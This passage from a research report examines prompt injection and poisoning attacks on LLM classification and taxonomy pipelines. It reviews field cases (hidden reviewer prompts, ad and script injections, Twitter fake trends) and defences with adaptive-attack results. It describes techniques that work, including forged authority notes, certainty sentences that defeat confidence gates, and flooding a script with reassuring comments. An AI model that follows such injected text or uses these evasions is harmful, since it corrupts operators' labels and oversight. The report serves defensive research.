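Retraining also lets an attacker remove genuine posts from a category. The idea comes from an attack on spam filters by Nelson and colleagues (2008). As Vassilev and colleagues summarise it, the attacker sends spam containing long sequences of words from legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learns to associate those words with spam and blocks more legitimate email. Because the messages really are spam, the attack needs no false labels.

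If a taxonomy pipeline discards spam before sorting the rest, planted junk posts full of words about parcels and couriers could teach a retrained classifier to discard genuine delivery complaints. The effect would probably be weaker than in the original attack on a spam filter, which assumed that the attacker knew the filter's training data and algorithm. The attack would also be easier to notice than a backdoor, because the classifier would make more mistakes on ordinary posts. As a defence, Nelson and colleagues proposed leaving a message out of the training set if adding it lowers the filter's accuracy. Testing every post this way would take a lot of computing for a large model.

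Some operators also let users report wrong labels and then train on the reports. An attacker with enough accounts can supply false labels through these reports without having to hijack the model. Attackers have already tried to corrupt what spam filters learn. Vectra AI lists at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam classifier between November 2017 and early 2018.

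## Has this happened outside experiments?

Researchers have found text aimed at automated reviewers planted in web pages, advertisements, program code and scientific papers. There is much less public evidence that such text changed a result, because outsiders can see the text but usually not how it affected the targeted system. In the clearest case of hidden text changing real output, conference organisers planted it themselves to catch reviewers who were breaking the rules. Cloudflare has also tested planted text on its own collection of malicious code, but those tests show only what could happen. The best-documented case of people manipulating topics by posting in volume was on Twitter, whose trends list was not an LLM system.

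### Injected text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After discarding tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they were left with 12,075 injections on 285 sites. The sites' operators wrote about 81% of them. Outside contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, wrote another 18%. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user posts, which are the closest match to planted posts.

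The true number of planted posts is probably higher, because a search for stock phrases finds commands more easily than false claims, and 99% of the injections in the full dataset tried to override the model's task directly. In *JevBreak*, a forged note about an earlier decision worked far better than a bare command on some models, and such a note might contain none of the phrases. Google has scanned an even larger collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, that scan covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. Google says that injections also occur on social media and that it will study those separately.

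Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found would probably fail. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, they asked for a summary of a page containing an injection. Smaller models followed the injection up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Summarising a page is a different task from choosing a label, so these results don't contradict the much higher rates in laboratory tests of label hijacks.

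### Advertisements and email

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on automated advertisement review. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The attacker had hidden them by methods such as shrinking the text to nothing, moving it off the screen or encoding it, and had labelled the techniques in the code. In some of the text, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, a claim similar to those in the forged review notes in the laboratory tests.

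Unit 42 calls this a "bypass" in its heading, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker. The page is therefore good evidence that someone intended to bypass an ad checker, but not that they succeeded.

Attackers also target the software that screens email. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, says the prompt injection it sees most often tries to confuse AI systems that analyse messages. Email filters are therefore a common target, at least among this company's customers, though the attacks may not work.

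### Cloudflare's tests on malicious scripts

Cloudflare, which also sells security services, lets customers run small programs called Workers on its network and automatically checks these programs for abuse. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (29 April 2026) describes scripts its researchers found in March that were written to manipulate these checks. One contained thousands of lines of comments (notes the computer ignores when it runs a program) telling AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was harmless. Cloudflare does not report that any of these scripts escaped detection.

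The company then took 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them used for phishing. It inserted between 1 and 1,000 similar comments at random points and asked seven models, in a total of 18,400 calls, whether each script was malicious. Without added comments, the models detected 67.3% of the scripts on average.

Detection fell to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. It was 77.0% when they made up 1% to 10%, and about 98% or more when they made up over a quarter. Cloudflare concludes that a few comments can push a model towards the wrong verdict, but a large number of them reveals the attack.

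The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because the comments' share of a file depends on the file's length as well as the number of comments. Twenty comments make up far less of a huge file than of a short one, and the models missed most of the huge files anyway.

| Size of script | Number of scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
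| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

When scripts of similar size are compared, twenty comments lowered detection by about five percentage points in the largest scripts and raised it by about five in the smallest. Across the seven models, twenty comments changed the average detection rate only from 68.0% to 67.4%, so file size probably explains most of the apparent drop to 53.3%. Cloudflare considers size the more important finding. Large scripts bury a few malicious lines in harmless library code, and some were too long for a model to read in full. Few posts are that long, but chat logs can be.

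The models also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. With 20 comments, detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% of the scripts to 67%, while detection by another model rose from 65% to 75%, and to 91% with 1,000 comments. With 1,000 comments, one model detected 68% of the scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian. An attacker who doesn't know which model the operator uses could easily make detection more likely.

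The comments may have done worse than the forged review notes in *JevBreak* partly because a model can check a claim of harmlessness against the code next to it. This is a guess, since Cloudflare did not test claims of an earlier decision separately. Cloudflare also generated the comments with software and does not name the seven models, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

At 1,000 comments, some of the stronger models returned garbled text or refusals instead of usable answers. A pipeline that blocks a script only after a clear verdict could then let the script through, even though the model never accepted the false claim.

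### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

In July 2025, journalists at Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the instructions were in white or tiny type and told any LLM reviewing the paper to praise it. Most of the papers came from computer science departments at 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Decoder. A professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI.

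*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers containing hidden prompts for AI reviewers. The instructions were to give a positive review in ten papers, to recommend acceptance in three, to do both in two, and to follow a detailed outline in three.

ICML's *Publication Ethics*, a policy page of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reports "a handful of cases" of hidden instructions among the papers accepted for 2025. The organisers learned of the practice only about a week before the conference, after they had made their decisions, so they let the papers stand and reported the authors to the conference's oversight bodies. ICML calls such instructions scientific misconduct. It had banned its reviewers from using LLMs, and nobody has shown that a model read the hidden text or that any of these papers would otherwise have been rejected.

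The following year, ICML's organisers used the technique themselves, adding hidden text to every submitted paper that told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. Software picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use an LLM. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

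This is strong evidence that text hidden in a document can change what an LLM writes about it in real use. It doesn't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used an LLM and then removed the phrases, or used a model that ignored the instruction. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The request was also easy, since a model could add two phrases without changing its assessment of the paper. Getting a model to recommend acceptance might be harder.

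The ICML result is therefore more relevant to the steps of a taxonomy pipeline that write free text than to the steps that choose a label. A planted phrase that ends up in a review is similar to one that ends up in a category summary, as happened in the CLIOPATRA experiments.

Another machine learning conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in the papers it sent out for review in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how this misled an honest reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, converted a paper into a Word document, which made the hidden text visible. He rejected the paper because he thought its authors had written the text, and withdrew his objection only after finding similar text in a second paper. An operator who finds an injection in a post could likewise wrongly blame its author, particularly if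 other people or software handled the text before it reached the pipeline.

### Fake trends on Twitter

For years, attackers manipulated Twitter's trends list, which showed words and hashtags that were suddenly popular. The list turned a stream of posts into public topics, though it used no LLM or written category definitions. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues worked out how the attackers did it in Turkey.

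Attackers who controlled many accounts had each one post the chosen keyword at about the same time, with a few random words to get past the spam filter. They usually deleted these posts within ten minutes. Twitter refreshed its trending list every five minutes and counted recent posts without checking whether they still existed. In about 71% of the cases that Elmas and colleagues could time, the attackers had deleted every post before the keyword appeared on the list. Anyone who then clicked on the trend saw none of those posts, and the attackers could fill the empty page with their own.

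Many of the accounts belonged to real people who had given their passwords to a scheme offering free followers. Quickly deleting the posts also hid them from the account owners. A decoy account that the research team signed up for the scheme posted 563 times in six months.

Elmas and colleagues measured the scale using an archive of 1% of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They found 32,895 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that took part. They counted a keyword once for each day it trended. They estimate that 94.8% of attacks succeeded, but this is probably too high because the sample could miss attacks with few posts. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5% of the top five daily trends in Turkey and 19.7% of the top ten worldwide.

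At least 90.6% of the fake trends that the team timed had started from nothing. Genuine users then adopted some of them, including a slogan for a candidate in the 2019 Istanbul election and another demanding that Syrians leave the country, but none adopted an advertisement for a café. Once genuine users adopt a planted topic, removing the original posts no longer removes the topic, and the same could be true of a planted name in sequential discovery.

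The method would not work unchanged on an LLM pipeline. Twitter was counting keywords, so meaningless posts were enough. A model that sorts posts by meaning would probably treat lists of random words as junk, so an attacker would need believable complaints instead.

### Would anyone notice a captured taxonomy?

None of these field reports describes attackers taking control of a long-running LLM taxonomy. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the investigators weren't looking for it. The large web scans checked for injected text but did not measure its effects on anyone's categories.

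An outsider would struggle to find a real case of this manipulation. The evidence is in the operator's saved posts, category names and definitions, which are often private. The operator has these records but may see no reason to examine them. A distorted category only produces a plausible chart, so it is less likely to draw complaints than a malicious script that passes review and eventually harms somebody. People also change what they write about, so a new category or a rising count is often genuine.

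Twitter's trends list was public, yet attackers had been manipulating it for four years when Elmas and colleagues reported the attacks to the company in July 2019. Turkish journalists had already written about fake trends, but measuring them required an archive that recorded when users deleted their posts. Few complaints pipelines keep a similar record. If attackers delete their posts after the pipeline has counted them, the counts and any new category names remain, but an investigator who goes back to the original site won't find the posts.

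The attacks people have found may also be unusually clumsy. One scam page had 24 injections with labels in its code, and one script had thousands of lines of reassurance. A few dozen invented complaints in ordinary language would have no such giveaway.

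## Can the text being classified be stopped from acting as an instruction?

A post can't be reliably stopped from acting as an instruction if a language model has to read it. Operators can make injected commands less likely to work, but most defences that researchers have tested against attackers who adapt to them have failed. Operators have more control over whether one post can affect another. When a pipeline only assigns labels, ordinary software can keep posts separate even if the model is easy to fool.

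Input isolation includes both keeping a post from acting as an instruction to the model and keeping it from affecting other posts. A method that does one may not help with the other.

### Marking the post as data

The simplest way to keep a post from acting as an instruction is to put delimiters around it, such as a pair of tags, and tell the model that everything between them is data. The software should also delete any copies of the tags from the post. Otherwise an attacker could type the closing tag and follow it with text that looks like the operator's. Spotlighting, introduced in 2024, marks or encodes the untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the operator's instructions. Sandwiching repeats the operator's instruction after the post.

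A model can still follow instructions inside such marks. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that a marked-off data section stopped every injection in a set of artificial CVs, but the screener was a simple program written to ignore instructions in that section. Barach acknowledges that the boundary would be only partly effective with a real model.

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, September 2025) reports tests of ten injections on five OpenAI models. Akdemir and Levy work for the job site Indeed, where some applicants hid commands to AI screeners in their CVs. The models labelled each CV from 0 to 4 on each of an employer's criteria, with 0 meaning no evidence that the candidate met it. Akdemir and Levy wrote the injections and tested them with 12 prompt designs and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. An injection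 succeeded if it significantly reduced the share of 0 labels.

The table shows how often the injections succeeded as the prompt gained more protection. Each row covers 50 experiments, one for each combination of model and injection. In a chat interface, a tool message holds text that software has fetched, and a user message holds what a person types.

| Treatment of the CV | Injections that succeeded |
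|---|---|
| Tool message, no protection | 54% |
| Tool message, in tags | 48% |
| Tool message, in tags, with a general warning that such text contains no instructions | 30% |
| Tool message, in tags, with a warning on either side that this candidate is attempting manipulation | 12% |
| User message, with the same tags and warnings | 4% |

Tags alone made little difference. The strongest warning accused every candidate of cheating, even if the CV contained no injection. Akdemir and Levy saw no harm from this on four of the five models, but o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They did not measure how the warnings affected overall label quality.

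With the best prompt for each model, none of the ten injections succeeded on four of the models, and two succeeded on the smallest, gpt-4.1-nano. Akdemir and Levy describe the result on the four models as full robustness to the attacks they tried, but some labels may still have changed, because an injection counted as successful only if its effect was statistically significant. Each experiment covered 485 labels, about a third of which would normally be 0. Roughly 24 labels would have to change to reach significance, and more after the correction for running so many tests, while an applicant needs only a few to change.

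The most successful injection was a claim that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate. It worked in 47% of its tests, while a basic command to ignore the instructions, followed by praise for the candidate, worked in 17%. This fits the results for forged review notes, which are also claims that someone with authority has already decided.

### Renaming the labels

Label Disguise Defense changes the classifier's labels so that an injected instruction to answer "negative" names a label no longer in use. The classifier outputs "good" or "bad", or even "cat" or "dog", instead of "positive" or "negative", and software translates the answer back. The model learns which word to use from a few worked examples in the prompt.

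*Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) tests this defence on 200 film reviews, each ending in a command to give the wrong label. Its latest version compares eight pairs of substitute words across nine model configurations, with a baseline that uses the ordinary labels and the same kind of examples and attacks. On average, substitutes related to sentiment, such as "happy" and "sad", beat this baseline in only three of the nine configurations. At least one pair beat it in seven, but Li and Shan could identify that pair only after seeing the results.

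Poorly chosen substitute labels can sharply reduce accuracy. GPT-5 classified 49% of the attacked reviews correctly with the ordinary labels, 61% with "happy" and "sad", and 2% with punctuation marks. When given examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 89% with ordinary labels and 83.1% with sentiment-related substitutes, so the substitutes lowered its score. They appear to help only when compared with the 82.5% it scored with ordinary labels and no examples.

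Li and Shan had no matching results for reviews without an attack, so they cannot tell whether a good pair of substitute names weakened the attack or just made the task easier. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who knew the substitute names. Even an attacker who doesn't know them could describe the desired category in other words and rely on the model to match the description to the substitute name. Substitute names would probably reduce accuracy more in a taxonomy of 20 categories, because models rely heavily on what category names mean.

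### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Ordinary tags are easy to imitate, and most models aren't specially trained to respect them. StruQ, from 2024, addressed both problems. As Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) explain in *May I have your Attention?*, StruQ reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data, and software deletes those tokens from incoming text. Its designers then trained a model on examples with and without injections, so that it learned to follow the operator's instruction and ignore any in the data.

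*SecAlign* (2024) kept the reserved tokens but trained the model on pairs of answers. For example, the operator asks for a recipe and the data says "omelette", followed by an injected question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is the recipe, and the bad answer is about yoga. Training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × [log(*P*(good) / *P*₀(good)) − log(*P*(bad) / *P*₀(bad))]),

where *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, *P*₀ is the probability from the original model, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

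OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, trains a model to give text from a tool less authority than a user's request or the operator's instructions. Pandya and colleagues say the method works on the same principles as StruQ and SecAlign, but they could not attack it because OpenAI has not published the implementation. In the Indeed tests, putting CVs in tool messages did not help by itself. Without any warning, injections succeeded 54% of the time in tool messages and 52% in user messages.

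*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign could severely reduce a model's ability to do other tasks. SecAlign's designers had put every simulated injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when the user had written it. On a benchmark of tasks that require software tools, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 59.8% of tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after it. Chen and colleagues moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data and used the model's own earlier answers as training targets. The model trained this way completed 84.5%.

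The September 2026 version of their paper reports that Meta-SecAlign works well against fixed injections. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, which tests whether a model carries out instructions it finds in data, and from 95.7% to 0.5% on AlpacaFarm, a test of the same kind.

Commercial models gave less consistent results. Injections succeeded against GPT-5 52.6% of the time on SEP but 1.0% on AlpacaFarm. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 74.6% and 0.5%. On the benchmark of tool tasks, where the models worked as agents, injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's score on one benchmark, particularly one for agents, to predict how it will handle posts.

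A defended model still has to understand posts that contain ordinary demands, such as the complaint "cancel my subscription". Chen and colleagues asked models to reword such sentences without obeying them. The trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

This training may not help much against false claims. Its simulated injections are instructions to do a different task, whereas a forged note in a complaint keeps the same task but includes a false statement that somebody has already decided the answer. In *JevBreak*, forged notes changed the labels from typed decision models even though those models receive the question and the record as separate inputs. Nobody seems to have tested Meta-SecAlign on such notes, so this weakness is an inference.

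### Why fixed attacks make a defence look better than it is

A defence may block every known attack because its designers built it with those attacks in mind. An attacker whose wording fails can try another. Testing a defence properly therefore requires adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for that defence and keeps revising until one works or resources run out.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this for 12 defences against prompt injection and against users who try to get harmful answers. They broke most of the defences in more than 90% of attempts, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Pandya and colleagues broke SecAlign in more than half of attempts, using up to 25 added tokens where its designers had allowed 20.

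| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Who ran the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| StruQ | Close to 0% | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |
| SecAlign on Llama-3 | Close to 0% | 57% | Pandya and colleagues |
| SecAlign on Mistral | Close to 0% | 75% | Pandya and colleagues |
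| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |

The tests used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. People were at least as good at breaking them as software was. More than 500 participants in a competition found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

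Many of the successful texts disguised their instructions rather than openly telling the model to abandon its task. Some presented the attacker's request as a step that company policy required first, and others imitated messages from the system. In one test, the operator asked for the sentiment of a text, but the attacker got the model to check for spam instead by redefining the task so that sentiment was only one clue to whether the text was spam.

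These figures are close to a worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and often feedback, and Pandya and colleagues also gave theirs full access to the model's weights. Someone who sends a complaint to a private pipeline may have none of these advantages. However, Yao and colleagues showed with handwritten editorial notes that an attacker doesn't always need them, although the models they tested had none of these defences.

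The Indeed results call for the same caution, because Akdemir and Levy chose the best prompt for each model after seeing the results on their ten injections, and they didn't revise the injections to get around that prompt. The results are good evidence that a strong warning stops the kind of text that applicants copy from one another, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who knows the warning and writes an injection that gives the model a reason to disregard it.

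Newer defences do better, though mostly in their designers' own tests. Chen and colleagues attacked Meta-SecAlign with an existing automated search, which succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% on the original model. They accept that the stronger attacks used by Nasr and colleagues still work, and conclude that prompt injection "is not solved". *SecOPD* (2026) trains a model on attacked text by comparing each token it writes with what the original model would have written after reading the clean version, and tests the result with an adaptive attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses six adaptive attacks, but on only 40 cases.

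*MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes injected passages before a model answers a question about a document. The filter's designers built an attack with full knowledge of how it works, and the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another. The filter looks for passages that have little to do with the question. If the question is which category a complaint belongs in, a forged note about the complaint's category is highly relevant, so the filter might well keep it.

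Another approach is to ask the model several times. In *SecInfer*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) vary the operator's prompt, discard any answer that isn't a permitted label, and choose the most common of the rest. They report that this works well, including against adaptive attacks they designed themselves. However, the filter won't catch an injection that makes the model choose a wrong label from the permitted list, and they found that ordinary majority voting fails when an injection pushes most of the answers towards the same wrong label.

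### Reducing a post to a few fixed fields

An operator can hide the post from the step that chooses the label. One model reads the post and fills in a short form, with fields such as the product (chosen from a list), the amount in dispute (a number), and whether the seller replied (yes or no). Software rejects any entry that does not fit its field. A second model, or a set of ordinary rules, then chooses the label from the form alone.

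*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests this for job applications, with fields such as years of experience. A command can't pass through a field that accepts only a number. Free-text fields give much less protection, as the attack on Clio's summaries showed.

The model that fills in the form still reads the post, so an attacker can try to make it enter false values. A form offers some protection if each field asks for a plain fact. Wang and colleagues found that misleading comments worked much less often on yes-or-no questions than on overall judgements, although the two sets of questions came from different material. A field that asks whether the complaint is about fraud would add little protection, because it repeats the labelling question.

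Forms also lose information. Two of the models that sorted van Nuenen's relationship posts might extract the same facts about a couple and still need the post's original wording to choose between "unequal effort" and "family conflict". And a form has no field for a subject that its designer didn't anticipate.

### Keeping one post from affecting another

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it, so the system should limit what can happen next. In a design they call map-reduce, a separate model call reads each item and returns a tightly restricted answer, and another step combines the answers. For example, a program that sorts files can use one call per file to choose a folder from a fixed list. A malicious file can then cause itself to be misfiled, but it can't affect the other files.

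For a labelling pipeline, this means putting one post in each prompt, so that a planted post cannot change a genuine post's label by sharing its prompt. Putting several posts in a prompt saves money but removes this protection. If each prompt holds 20 posts, and the 100 planted posts in the running example are scattered at random among 10,000 genuine ones, about 1,700 genuine posts will share a prompt with a planted post, and any of their labels could change.

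Each call also needs a fresh context. If the software sends posts one at a time but keeps earlier ones in the same conversation, the model still reads them when it labels the next. The same problem arises when the prompt includes topic names, stored examples or other state that other posts have shaped. Sequential discovery therefore doesn't isolate posts, even though the model reads them one by one.

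Finally, software should check the model's answer against the closed label set and pass on only a valid label. It should discard everything else, including any explanation, because an explanation may quote or paraphrase an injection and so expose any later model that reads it. Ordinary code can count the labels, so no model needs to read them together.

With these measures, 100 planted posts can change only their own 100 labels in that run, even if the attacker fools the model every time. This limit no longer holds if the operator later uses the labels to train a classifier or revise the categories.

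### Why naming a cluster is harder to isolate

A cluster's name has to describe what many posts have in common, so a model usually reads a sample of them together. The model also has to write free text, because nobody knows the name in advance. The naming step therefore breaks two of the rules that protect labelling.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar case, an application that summarises product reviews, though they don't discuss clusters. They call a design that puts all the raw reviews in one prompt "highly susceptible to prompt injections". Their alternative uses a separate call to check each review against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", and then adds up the results. This requires somebody to list the categories before the model reads the reviews. They suggest a model could propose the list, but a model that hasn't seen any reviews will miss problems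 that nobody expected. Finding those problems is often why people let a model invent the taxonomy.

A possible compromise is to have the model suggest a name for each sampled post in a separate call. Software would then group similar suggestions and take a name from the largest group. In the running example, where about eight of the 50 sampled posts are planted, a planted name would win only if no group of genuine suggestions were larger. The chosen name might be poor, because a model given only one complaint can't identify what it shares with the rest. Nobody appears to have tested this method on planted posts.

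An operator can also keep a category's name away from later models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a dual LLM pattern, in which the model in charge of a task receives only a placeholder for untrusted text, and ordinary software inserts the text at the end. A pipeline could refer to "category 7" internally and add the name when it produces the report. A planted name would then reach human readers but no other model. This won't work if a later step has to assign posts to categories by meaning, because that step needs to read the name or definition.

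Training offers little reassurance here because Chen and colleagues have not tested injections that reinforce one another across several untrusted messages, as a batch of planted posts in one cluster could.

### Better models or better system design?

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the model itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that training and detection will probably never give guarantees with the current kind of language model. They point out that small changes to a picture can still fool image classifiers after more than a decade of research. They would rather restrict a system to a narrow task and make sure a fooled model can't do much harm. David C also thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

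Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about training. It adds no overhead when the model runs, and in their tests it also worked on kinds of tasks the training data didn't cover. They expect steady improvements to bring progress against strong attacks, and they point to newer methods that train on stronger attacks. They don't claim that training alone will be enough, and they see restrictions on the system as complementary.

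Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks failed, which supports the case for guarantees. But they also note that generating new attacks throughout training made image classifiers meaningfully more robust against the kinds of attack used in training, and only those.

Most work on guarantees concerns agents, which can send emails or delete files. A rule that blocks those actions prevents the damage even if the model attempts them. Liu and colleagues point out that such rules don't help when a model only produces text. In a classification pipeline, the damage is a wrong label, and a rule can't block wrong labels unless the right ones are already known. System design can protect the labels on other people's posts, but a post's own label depends on how well the model resists instructions in the text. A pipeline for posts therefore needs both protective design and a resistant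 model, and even together they don't guarantee that clusters will be named correctly.

### A false post that the model reads correctly

Even perfect isolation would not stop the simplest attack, which is to post an invented complaint that contains no injection. The classifier would label the complaint correctly based on its text, and the count for that label would still rise.

Barach excludes visible false claims from *ResumeShield* because separating instructions from data can't stop them. The model is already treating them as data, as the operator intended. Barach also cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs, around 1% of which contained hidden injections. The study reports that invented qualifications can work more reliably than injected instructions, because many hiring systems reduce a CV to fixed fields before scoring it, and fields that keep out commands still accept a false number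 of years of experience.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit in their designs. An attacker who could trick a model into treating a file as an invoice could instead submit a real invoice, and a reviewer who wants a product to score well in every category can write a glowing review. To reject an invented complaint about a late parcel, the operator needs evidence from outside the post, such as the order's delivery record.

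## Can confidence scores, detectors or a second model catch a hijacked label?

Each of these checks can catch some hijacked labels, but an attacker who expects the check can usually get past it. None of them helps against an invented complaint.

### How a confidence gate works

Many classifiers return a probability for every label with each answer. If the chosen label has a probability of 0.99, the other labels were very unlikely, while at 0.55 another label may have come close. A confidence gate sends a label to a person for review when its probability falls below a threshold. The operator can use the gate without knowing which label an attacker wants.

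The operator can choose the threshold without having seen an attack. They run clean posts through the classifier and set the threshold so that only a small share of those posts, such as 5%, score below it. This share is the false alarm rate. A higher threshold catches more hijacks but also sends more honest posts to reviewers.

Yao and colleagues tested such a gate on news articles sorted into four topics. The gate raised an alarm on any answer less confident than the fifth-least-confident answer on a set of 100 clean articles, which keeps false alarms on new clean articles to at most 5% on average. They tested it on 200 other articles, both clean and with added notes. The test covered the three models they accessed through online services (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash) and two they ran themselves, open-bosun (a typed decision model with public weights) and a small encoder that judges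 whether one sentence follows from another.

### Why a good ranking can still let hijacks through

A common measure of how well a warning sign works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Across five kinds of added text, each in three positions, Yao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on four of the five models. On open-bosun it was 0.55, which may be no better than chance.

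Low confidence is a worse detector than those four results suggest. On the three online models, the gate missed 51% to 70% of the hijacks caused by the plain editorial note, which contains no claim of certainty. On the other two models, it missed 87% to 97%.

Confidence scores can have a high AUROC even when a gate based on them catches no hijacks, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the operator has 100 clean posts, and the model's confidence in its chosen label is 0.99 on 90 of them, 0.75 on six and 0.60 on four. The operator sets the gate's threshold at the confidence of the fifth-least-confident post, 0.75, so the gate flags the four clean posts below it. Now suppose an attacker produces 100 hijacks, all with a confidence of 0.80. Each is less confident than 90 of the 100 clean posts, so the AUROC is 0.90, but the gate catches none of them because they are all above the threshold.

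AUROC compares hijacks with all the clean posts, most of which are near certain, but the threshold depends only on the few least confident clean posts. In the real test, the threshold was a probability of 0.62 to 0.70 on the online models. In an example from another run, the plain note moved a sports article from sports at 1.00 to world news at 0.80. Despite that large drop in confidence, a gate with a threshold of 0.62 to 0.70 would not flag the article.

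### Asking the model to be certain

An attacker can raise the probability of the wrong label by asking for a high one. When Yao and colleagues added the longer certainty sentence, which asks for full probability on the chosen topic, the gate missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on the online models.

| | gpt-6-luna | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain note** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
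| Median probability of the hijacked label | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Hijacks missed by the gate | 67% | 51% | 70% |
| **Note with certainty sentence** | | | |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Median probability of the hijacked label | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hijacks missed by the gate | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. A sentence saying only that the label was certain raised the share of hijacked articles missed to between 67% and 92%. The attacker can also shift the models' confidence scores by requesting specific numbers. When the note asked gpt-6-luna for a probability of 0.5, its median on the hijacked articles was 0.72, and when the note asked for 1.0, the median was 0.98.

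In the made-up example, raising the threshold to 0.85 catches every hijack but increases false alarms from four to ten. Accepting more false alarms didn't help against text that Yao and colleagues had found by searching for high confidence. Even with a 10% target for false alarms, 99% to 100% of attacks on the online models hijacked the label and passed the gate. On open-bosun, hijacks from the searched text had a median confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for clean answers, so a gate would have flagged clean articles first.

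The figure of 51% to 70% for the plain note is uncertain. The threshold depends on a few of the 100 calibration articles, and the 95% intervals for the three online models span 21% to 100%. Four runs with different articles or thresholds gave 42% to 76%. Yao and colleagues also did not include this measure in the analysis plans they fixed before collecting the data. The result for the certainty sentence is much firmer, at 92% to 100% across two runs.

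The gate tests used only English news articles with four labels and mostly one prompt per model, and no prompt told the model to disregard instructions in the article. Low confidence was also a weaker sign of a hijack when the models sorted questions by topic, which is a harder task. The AUROC on that task was 0.57 to 0.75 for the online models and close to chance for the other two. Yao and colleagues did not test the gate on that task, but it would probably do worse on a taxonomy of 20 overlapping categories. Many honest posts would get low probabilities, which would lower the threshold and let more hijacks through.

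### Gates on other decision models

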